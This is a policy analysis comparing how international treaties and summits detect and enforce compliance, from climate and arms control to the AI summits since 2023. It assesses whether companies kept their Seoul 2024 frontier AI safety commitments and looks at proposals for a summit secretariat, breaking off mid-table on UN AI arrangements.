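The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first exit took effect in November 2020, and a new president rejoined in February 2021. The second took effect on 27 January 2026. The government then gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. The United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date of that exit, so the country is still a member of the convention for now. Returning to Paris may be harder this time, because only members of the convention can join it and American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

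The exit also distorts the measured gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver. The gap appears to have narrowed, but according to Mail & Guardian this is largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reported that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

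The remaining members met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 and failed to agree on an overall political statement. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). They wanted it to repeat a promise from the 2023 conference in Dubai to move away from fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), an account from a network that campaigns for developing countries, blames the EU for the collapse and says many of those countries would have accepted the text.

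Even so, the conference adopted 46 other decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, on matters such as carbon markets and the management of a climate adaptation fund. A summit process that depended on a leaders' declaration would have produced little in those two weeks. The permanent process kept the technical work going, and the next conference is already set for Addis Ababa in 2027.

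That continuity also makes postponement easy. Governments could not agree in Antalya on what features a national target should have, so the item moves automatically to the next session under the climate convention's draft rules. Those rules are still a draft after three decades because governments have never agreed on how to vote, so they decide by consensus. The ozone treaty's members, by contrast, can tighten a timetable over a minority's objections.

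The Paris Agreement has a permanent secretariat, regular reports and annual meetings, and independent researchers publish detailed estimates of the climate shortfall. In the CFC-11 case, outside measurements exposed a breach of the Montreal Protocol, and its parties could ask China to account for it. Parties to the Paris Agreement cannot use measurements of the shortfall in this way, because a government that sets a weak target and reports it on time has complied with the agreement.

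## What the regimes have in common, and what statistical studies of treaties find

The Paris Agreement gives its members no standard for judging whether a country's target is too weak, and most of the other arrangements lack some other component. The table compares twelve of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Form | In operation | Who detects breaches | Who enforces | Under strain | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
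| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | Standing verifier | Since 1957 | Inspectors, often with outside tips | Security Council, subject to veto | North Korea expelled inspectors; Iran shut them out of most sites | Working in most countries, but cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium |
| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Standing verifier | Since 1997 | Inspectors | Members by vote; Security Council | Syria's government lied for 11 years | Back in Syria, but short of a quarter of its budget |
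| Biological weapons | Review meetings, four staff | Since 1975 | Nobody | Security Council, subject to veto | Secret Soviet programme | Members still discussing verification |
| Partial test ban | Treaty only | Since 1963 | The parties' own sensors | The parties | Testing moved underground | In force |
| Complete test ban | Standing monitor | Since 1996 | Global sensor network | Nobody | Recorded six North Korean tests | Not in force; few countries have tested |
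| New START | Mutual inspection | 2011–2026 | The parties' inspectors and satellites | The other party | Russia stopped inspections and data | Expired in February |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Summits only | 2010–2016 | Members' own reports | Nobody | Russia boycotted the last one | Over; some security scores falling |
| G7 and G20 | Summits only | Since the 1970s and 2008 | Outside researchers | Nobody | New US president neglected G20 pledges | Still meeting |
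| Financial Action Task Force | Peer review, permanent staff | Since 1989 | Assessors from other members | Banks and investors | Members suspended Russia | Open-ended mandate |
| Montreal Protocol | Secretariat and committee | Signed 1987 | Members' reports; outside scientists | Members, through trade limits and funding | Illegal CFC-11 in China | Almost 99% of the chemicals phased out |
| Kyoto Protocol | Secretariat and enforcement branch | First targets, 2008–2012 | Compliance committee | Enforcement branch | Canada withdrew | Paris has taken its place |
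| Paris Agreement | Secretariat and expert review | Adopted 2015 | Expert reviewers; outside researchers | Nobody | United States left twice | Operating, far short of its goal |

The two treaties with international inspectorates also have some of the worst known breaches. This is weak evidence against inspectors, because governments create inspectorates where cheating is tempting and trust is low. Such treaties could have more breaches than others even if inspectors reduce cheating.

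No international body in the table both finds breaches and imposes a heavy penalty for them. Kyoto's enforcement branch came closest, but Canada left the protocol before the branch could act.

Having a permanent staff is also a weaker predictor of survival than one might expect. The three arrangements that have ended (New START, Kyoto's first targets and the Nuclear Security Summits) all had a planned end. The partial test ban and the G7 have neither a permanent secretariat nor an end date, and both are still in place. An arrangement can outlast its original end date, as the Financial Action Task Force, which started with a one-year mandate, did because its members kept renewing it. Governments may also put end dates on the commitments they are least sure about, in which case the date reflects weak support rather than causing the failure.

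### What 224 studies found

Twelve cases are too few to settle much, so larger samples are useful. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. They pooled 199 estimates from 82 of these studies, which covered 53 treaties.

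The studies measured very different things, such as child labour and foreign investment. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate. If a treaty reduces some harm by 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, Z is 4. If it reduces the harm by 10 points with a standard error of 8, Z is only 1.25, below the value of about 2 at which researchers normally rule out chance. A pooled Z-statistic therefore shows how clearly an effect can be distinguished from chance, but is a poor guide to its size.

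Trade and finance treaties mostly did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties either have not worked or lack rigorous studies. The title reflects only the first of these two very different findings.

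Reciprocity may be one reason trade treaties succeed. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* notes that World Trade Organization members exchange concessions, so a member that loses out can bring a claim. A government that abuses its own citizens does no comparable damage to other members of a human rights treaty. Trade also produces plentiful data, which tends to shrink the standard error and so raise Z even when the effect is no larger.

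The team then looked at how treaties outside trade and finance were designed. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, were the only design choice that seemed to help. Mechanisms for transparency, oversight and complaints made no detectable difference.

This seems to count against standing bodies whose main job is monitoring. It also fits the deterrence inequality, because oversight mostly raises the chance of detection (p) and has little effect on the loss that follows (L).

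But the evidence on enforcement is very narrow. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties and two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, while none of the other 28 did. Excluding trade and finance leaves only two environmental treaties with enforcement mechanisms to compare with 31 treaties without them. No human rights or security treaty in the sample had an enforcement mechanism, so the review cannot show how one would affect such treaties.

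The result on oversight does not mean that oversight never works. Governments may reserve it for the hardest problems, which would hide any benefit. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) cites research in which countries that reported to human rights monitoring bodies went on to improve their practices.

Some of the review's other results favour summits. Treaties from smaller negotiating forums seemed to do better, perhaps because consensus among many governments weakens a text. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from later legal steps. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that they were much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty took effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does. If so, much of a treaty's value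 comes from the kind of event a summit provides. But the same pattern would appear if governments changed course for their own reasons and then signed.

### Signing after the change

Political scientists had already debated this possibility in the case of the IMF. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, a member can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The IMF neither rewards members for signing nor punishes them for refusing. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that signing still constrains governments, because breaking the promise would damage their reputation with investors. After controlling for economic conditions, she found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions.

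Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for non-signatories. The treaty may explain little of this 50-point gap, because selection alone could produce one nearly as large.

Imagine 100 countries. Sixty have governments that favour open payments and impose restrictions 20% of the time, while the other 40 do so 80% of the time. Signing changes nothing. If 50 of the 60 sign and nobody else does, signatories have restrictions 20% of the time, and the rate for everyone else is

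(10 × 20% + 40 × 80%) ÷ 50 = 68%

The gap is 48 points, and the treaty caused none of it.

The real data show a similar pattern. About four years before countries signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually urged members to lift their restrictions before signing. Von Stein doubts that governments were behaving well in advance to build a good reputation, partly because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing.

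Controlling for economic conditions does not remove the problem if a government's commitment to open payments is itself impossible to measure. Von Stein therefore estimated the decision to sign and the decision to restrict together:

tendency to sign = measured factors + u

tendency to restrict = measured factors + e

Here u and e stand for everything the data leave out. If they are unrelated, the ordinary method gives the right answer. But if governments that are unusually keen to sign are also unusually reluctant to restrict payments, u and e move in opposite directions, and the ordinary method attributes the effect of the governments' own preferences to the treaty. Von Stein estimated the correlation between u and e among signatories at −0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1.

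With this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them. By the second year the effect was almost zero, whereas the ordinary method put it at 23 points. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect that the ordinary method found, depending on the year.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. They also objected that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about the distribution of the unobservable terms u and e. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they got results close to the original ones.

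The exchange did not settle the size of the effect, but it showed that two reasonable methods, applied to the same countries and years, can produce an estimate of a large effect or of almost none. The 82 studies that Hoffman and colleagues pooled have the same problem to varying degrees, and pooling does not remove it.

Even if von Stein is right, the IMF itself may have influenced its members. Its staff met them every year and pressed them to lift restrictions before they signed anything. Von Stein suggests that this work and the screening of applicants mattered more than the legal promise or any punishment for breaking it. A standing body could therefore change behaviour even if the commitment it oversees adds little by itself.

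A later analysis of the same promise, co-written by Warren, is also relevant to what happens when leaders leave office. It found that compliance depended partly on whether the executive had moved to the left or right since the promise was made, even though the IMF and its rules had not changed.

### Organisations that outlive their work

Standing bodies last less reliably than their permanent mandates suggest. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 international organisations created since 1815 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, cite this death rate but show that major organisations die much less often than minor ones, and identify 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

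Survival is a low standard for success, though. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were what she calls zombies, which continue to exist without making much progress on their mandates. Excluding the dead organisations, roughly four in ten were zombies.

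The organisations that stayed active tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. Causation probably runs both ways, since talented people avoid inactive organisations. Gray's sample also consists of economic organisations, and an inspectorate with a fixed schedule of visits may be less likely to become inactive. The four-person biological weapons unit could not do much more than it does, however good its staff, because members never gave it the authority.

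In a later policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and other activities with its own past record, which would help distinguish a temporary dip from a real decline. For example, the OPCW's planned pause in December would show up as a dip, although its legal mandate is unchanged.

Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, studied withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that a single exit rarely threatens an organisation's survival, but several exits raise the risk that it will cease to exist. The exit of a dominant regional power can lead the remaining members to reform the organisation. These findings are somewhat reassuring for members of the Paris Agreement, but if the agreement survives a large emitter's withdrawal, it will still no longer cover that country's emissions.

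Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organisations with large and varied memberships survive longer, whereas Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties from smaller forums tend to work better. Designers may therefore face a trade-off, because a broad membership helps an organisation survive but may weaken the commitments it oversees.

### What separated the commitments that held

Commitments held better where outsiders could see the conduct. Ballast tanks, missile silos and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere are hard to hide. Governments can much more easily conceal stocks of germs, stored tactical warheads and the quality of guards at a reactor, and they either broke their commitments on these or left others unable to tell whether they had kept them. Negotiators can sometimes make violations easier to detect by regulating something more visible, as they did with ballast tanks on oil tankers.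 Visibility alone does not ensure compliance, since North Korea conducted nuclear tests that other countries could detect.

The regimes also needed someone willing to penalize violators. Penalties were most dependable when the enforcers were protecting their own interests, as banks do when they avoid countries on the Financial Action Task Force's lists. They were least dependable in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action against an ally.

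Giving benefits to countries that complied often worked where threats would not have, most clearly under the Montreal Protocol. But the commitment then depends on whoever provides the benefits, as the nuclear deal with Iran depended on the United States.

Between meetings, domestic agencies do most of the work. *International environmental agreements and imperfect enforcement* (2023) examines CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. More than 20 years after the treaty listed a species, its population had grown by about 66% in countries with thorough enforcement. It made no difference whether the treaty banned trade in the species or only restricted it. Countries that enforce wildlife law well probably protect animals in other ways too, so the treaty may not explain all of the growth.

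A voluntary World Health Organization code on recruiting foreign health workers had much less effect. Researchers interviewed people who knew the policies of four high-income countries, after 11 months and again after four years. Both times, most reported no significant change as a direct result of the code, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*. The study draws on earlier work by Hoffman and Røttingen, who thought that a health treaty needs incentives that match its members' interests, institutions that promote compliance, and well-funded groups that push for action. The banks and remittance companies that lobbied for laws against terrorist financing were such groups.

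Detectable conduct, a willing enforcer, benefits and capable domestic agencies plausibly explain why some regimes succeed, but the list comes from the same cases it explains. Each feature can be present or absent, so there are 16 possible combinations, more than there are arrangements in the table. The features also tend to appear together. The Montreal Protocol had some version of all four, so its success cannot show which of them a new agreement could do without.

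### Where standing bodies and summits each did more

Standing bodies did best at work that takes longer than a leader's term, such as the OPCW's decade of questioning Syria. At summits, leaders left such work to their successors. The OPCW and the Montreal Protocol's bodies could also take on new tasks without a new treaty.

Summits did more to get things started. Leaders revived the stalled amendment on nuclear security, and their meetings led to missile inspections under the INF Treaty and to the creation of the Financial Action Task Force. Through their 1991 pledges, they also withdrew tactical nuclear weapons faster than they could have under a treaty.

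It is harder to say how much a standing body helps governments keep their summit pledges. The closest thing to a direct statistical comparison is the three-point difference Kirton found in the G20, which could easily reflect the subjects of the pledges.

There are too few cases to answer several other questions. Inspectors may deter breaches, but nobody can count the breaches that governments decided against. Almost all the evidence on how an inspectorate copes when a great power is the suspect comes from Russia. The Nuclear Security Summits ended while the G7 continued, but the two differ in size, subject and purpose, so comparing them cannot show what keeps a summit process going. The Financial Action Task Force is an encouraging example of a summit initiative that became a permanent reviewer backed by a penalty, but it is the only one.

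## The AI summits since 2023 and what became of their commitments

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and Switzerland will host a fifth in 2027. Like the Nuclear Security Summits, the series began as one leader's project, in this case British prime minister Rishi Sunak's. It has no treaty or permanent staff. The most specific promises came from companies at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. There are now more than two years of evidence on whether the companies kept them.

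### From safety to impact

| Summit | Main government texts | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of the most capable AI | 28 countries and the EU | None of those attending |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration; ministers' statement on risk thresholds | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China, both times |
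| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on the benefits and spread of AI | 86 countries at first | None of the leading AI powers |

At Bletchley, the United States and China signed the same warning about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best that exist. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories made only mild promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies to deal with them, and meet again in 2024.

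A smaller group of leaders, without China, met AI companies on the second day to discuss safety testing. Four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Nearly six months later, three of the four had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

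The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that ministers in Seoul had agreed to develop shared thresholds for when an AI model would pose severe risks, for example by helping somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. This was probably the closest governments have come at these summits to a common standard that somebody could check, but the Paris summit produced no such thresholds.

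France called its event the AI Action Summit and added subjects such as culture and the future of work. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China signed the Paris statement after not signing in Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately cover national security.

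India's AI Impact Summit produced a declaration of voluntary initiatives. The United States signed this time, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. It could sign while holding that position because the declaration required little of it. Companies also made new promises in New Delhi, to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, but neither promise would stop the release of a dangerous model.

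Each summit's host sets the agenda, which explains much of the drift away from safety. Wider membership may also have contributed. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties from smaller forums tend to work better, and the AI summits' texts became looser as the number of signatories roughly tripled.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the Seoul summit. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported.

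Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it manages severe risks, by the Paris summit. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company must assess its models' risks, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how it will stay below them. If it cannot stay below them, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

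That last promise is remarkable for a voluntary text, but the wording leaves companies a lot of freedom. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate," and may change its approach if it publishes the reasons. It should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but the text doesn't specify who should do this. Companies have to explain how, "if at all," outsiders help check that they follow their frameworks.

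Nobody could formally declare a breach, because Britain and South Korea announced the commitments without giving themselves the power to judge whether they were kept, and later hosts did not gain that power. The G7 lacks it too, and in both cases outsiders took on the work of tracking compliance.

### Who published, and when

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Seoul promise covers halting both the development and the deployment of a model, and METR also recorded which frameworks set conditions for each. The table combines those findings with the list of missing companies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

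| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Framework without either | Cohere |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks across the company's models | IBM, Samsung |
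| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) had published safety policies, but only six (30%) had written down conditions for both kinds of halt. None of the three Chinese signatories had published anything, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. Mistral, France's leading developer, had not published a policy either, although France hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

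Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before Seoul, and the commitments drew on them. For these three, the promise was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that it required little they would not have done anyway. The summit more plausibly influenced the other nine companies that published frameworks. About half of the 12 frameworks came out in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Companies seem to have been working to a deadline, though some may also have been preparing for European rules, which were then in draft.

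METR had counted 12 frameworks by March 2025 and still counted 12 in December. As with the Nuclear Security Summits, the pressure eased once the deadline had passed, and no later AI summit has set a new deadline for the eight companies without a framework.

Even companies that met the deadline drew criticism. The Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group that tracks the commitments, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, as well as Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. The group checked whether the documents contained everything in the Seoul text, which is a stricter test than whether they existed.

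### What the frameworks are worth

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

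Those criteria require much more than the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score is not a breach. Aviation also had decades to develop its practices. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the standard was not simply out of reach.

Vague wording is a major reason for the low scores. In most frameworks, the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate," and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Words such as "severe" were usually not tied to a measurement, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a model had reached that level of risk. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on using internal auditors.

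Some companies had also weakened their frameworks since first publishing them. Companies had been asked in the Seoul text to give reasons for such changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

A company might do more or less than these documents describe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and proposes that they hire outside reviewers to find out. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to do so. Such a review would be better than none, but the reviewer would resemble an accountant more than an inspector, because the company chooses and pays the reviewer and can decide how much to publish.

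### Two disputes that nobody could settle

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025. It published no safety documentation until 16 April, when it released a six-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had honoured the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's institute, had examined the model. It acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

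Both sides had a case. The companies had promised to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on what their models can do, but the text does not require them to publish the results before release. Google had also labelled the first version experimental. A standing body might have settled what the promise meant, as the IMF did with its lending rules. Without one, the argument ended unresolved. The three-week delay did no known harm, but the text would not rule out the same delay for a more dangerous model.

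Anthropic's case matters more because it concerns the promise to stop development. The company published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. It has since revised the policy several more times, and the archive in METR's *Published company policies* now runs to version 3.4.

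It is debatable whether the change broke the Seoul commitments, and again nobody had the authority to decide. The promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds contains no exception for competition. But the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic did explain its change.

Anthropic also had the same chief executive throughout, so the change was not a case of new leaders neglecting what their predecessors signed, which is how summit pledges usually decay. Stronger competition had increased the gain from breaking the promise (g in the deterrence inequality). Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little good if the others catch up. But a company that will stop only if its rivals do needs a reliable way to know what they are doing, and the Seoul commitments provide none. According to Stelling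 and colleagues, several companies already measured risk relative to competitors in 2025, which could let standards fall across companies without any of them breaking its own rules.

### Legislators pick up the commitments

Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A public authority could now find a breach by companies covered by these rules.

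Even if detection were certain, the California fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company, leaving aside the damage to its reputation. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a company that promises little is less likely to commit a violation.

Still, some supporters hoped the commitments would work this way. When the companies signed in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary promises, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, expected them to lay the foundation for domestic laws. Both comments appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The summits helped spread a practice that lawmakers then made compulsory.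 But the laws don't cover companies outside those jurisdictions, including the Chinese signatories when they sell only at home.

### What continues between summits

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. It reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025 for Paris. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit. The report is modeled on the IPCC but is much smaller and has no treaty basis.

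The report has so far survived a change of government in Britain, which provides its secretariat, and two changes in the summits' theme. But it reviews research and has no mandate to judge whether anyone is keeping their commitments, though the 2026 edition cites outside assessments of company frameworks, including those by METR and SaferAI. The United States supported the first full edition but declined to back the second. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel, which could reinforce the report or compete with it.

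A second product of the summits is the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test AI models. Ten countries and the EU declared their intention to create it in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They talked of sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and developing common tests. By early 2025 the network's members were the EU and nine countries, including Kenya, Japan and the United States but not China.

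In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its two best-known members had already dropped the word that year, becoming Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since members test the same models in different languages, try out ways of testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and compare methods so that results from one country can be interpreted in another.

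This could be useful groundwork for verification, because inspectors need an agreed way to measure before they can judge anyone. But the network is closer to a standing committee of national laboratories than to an inspectorate, since it has no power to demand access to a model or to publish a finding against a company. Each institute answers to its own government, and its access usually depends on what companies agree to, as the early trouble over pre-release testing suggests.

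The G7 began a parallel process at its 2023 summit in Hiroshima. That October, the seven governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire through which companies can report how they apply the code, including how they identify risks, secure their models and label AI-generated content.

Twenty organisations had taken part by September 2025, when the OECD published a first analysis. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with several Japanese firms. The reports follow a common form, which the Nuclear Security Summits never achieved, and they make it easier to compare companies. But the OECD does not audit the answers. If a company reports that it tests its models for dangerous abilities, nobody checks that the tests took place or what they found. The annual returns under the Biological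 Weapons Convention have the same weakness, although the convention's members have at least agreed that they should file them.

### Pageantry or useful informality

In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, written for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2024) calls the series "summit pageantry." She argues that the meetings produce symbolic declarations that can hide the need for enforceable rules, and that companies can choose which voluntary norms to follow. Four months before the Paris summit, she warned that it might sideline safety in favour of economic growth. It did, and the New Delhi summit continued in the same direction.

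Other critics care more about who can take part. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* criticises organisers for relegating civil society groups to last-day sessions in out-of-the-way rooms, and warns that visas and Geneva's prices could keep people away in 2027. This complaint conflicts somewhat with the first, because a larger and more varied summit is fairer but will probably make it harder to agree on anything enforceable.

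The best-developed defence is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin School. They credit the lack of formal structure with some of the early success. Hosts could shape the event to their own priorities, which gave them a reason to invest political effort in it, and the next meeting was always close enough to serve as a deadline. They also think the summits gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence. The memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, and one of its main co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, so it is partly an insiders' view.

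The record supports this defence for the first 15 months. At Seoul, for example, companies made a promise that fell due at the next summit. But the argument depends on frequent summits, and they are becoming less frequent. The gap was about six months before Seoul, nine before Paris and a year before New Delhi, and it will be 16 months before Geneva. Informality also left the series at risk of ending. Shortly before the Paris summit, according to GovAI's *The AI Summit Series*, there were no public plans for any meeting after it.

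Csernatoni's charge is too broad if it covers the Seoul summit, which got several companies to write down safety rules they had not published before. It fits the later meetings better. Part of the disagreement is about what a summit is for. All four failed if the standard is a binding treaty. Seoul probably had some effect on what companies had published by early 2025, though nobody can say how many of the nine new frameworks would have appeared anyway.

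### A secretariat and two tracks

Velasco and colleagues wanted to keep the summits' political energy and add institutional memory. Their 2025 memo proposes splitting participation into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance and safety of advanced AI and might consist of 15 countries and the EU, including both the United States and China, with the leading companies present at least as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public. The split is meant to let a small group negotiate without shutting everyone else out.

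They compare three kinds of secretariat:

| Option | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | Past, present and next hosts work together, as in the G20 | Records and knowledge get lost |
| Hybrid | A small permanent team stays on, and each host adds its own staff | Needs steady funding |
| Formal secretariat | An independent office tracks commitments between summits | Expensive, less flexible, and needs a host that all members trust |

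The memo recommends the hybrid. A formal secretariat would provide the most continuity, but its location would be contentious. The OECD has the experience, for example, but China is not a member. Governments might also lose interest in hosting if an office had already fixed the programme. The secretariat would also have to grow out of the summits, whereas most international summits grow out of an organisation already created by treaty. The Financial Action Task Force developed in roughly this way, but it took 30 years to get an open-ended mandate.

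The memo suggests that three consecutive hosts coordinate on the agenda and that a committee of Track 1 members maintain a multiyear plan for it. The host would keep control of Track 2. Countries would bid to host, with some rotation between regions, and the choice would be final two years before the summit. Summits would stay annual, with technical and ministerial meetings in between to check progress on earlier promises.

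Eighteen months later, little of this had happened. In their update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) report that the series still has informal structures, an agenda set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, which they think limits its long-term influence on policy. They again argue for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings, and warn that the growing public side of the summits should not displace the work on frontier AI. The main advance is that governments have named hosts through 2028. Geneva's dates, 21 and 22 June 2027, were public almost a year in advance (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

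These reforms would fix the most obvious fault, that nobody is responsible for keeping track of what was promised. A secretariat could have written to the eight missing companies in March 2025 and every few months after that. It could have asked Google when safety documentation was due and sent the answer to the other signatories. It would cost very little compared with an inspectorate. But the proposed secretariat would rely on what companies choose to disclose. It could report that a framework was missing far more easily than that a company had ignored one, and it would have had no power to hold Anthropic to its pledge to pause.

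For now, Partnership on AI, a non-governmental group, is trying to do part of the job. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, it promises to track progress on past and future summit commitments. Its members include some of the companies that made those commitments.

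## UN, Shanghai, US–China and White House arrangements on AI

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, but governments have created other arrangements alongside them since 2025. Some have a continuing mandate, while others depend on a few leaders. None gives an international official the right to check what a company or government is doing with AI.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Timing | Power to check anyone |
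|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly report, three-year remit | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | July 2026 and May 2027 | None |
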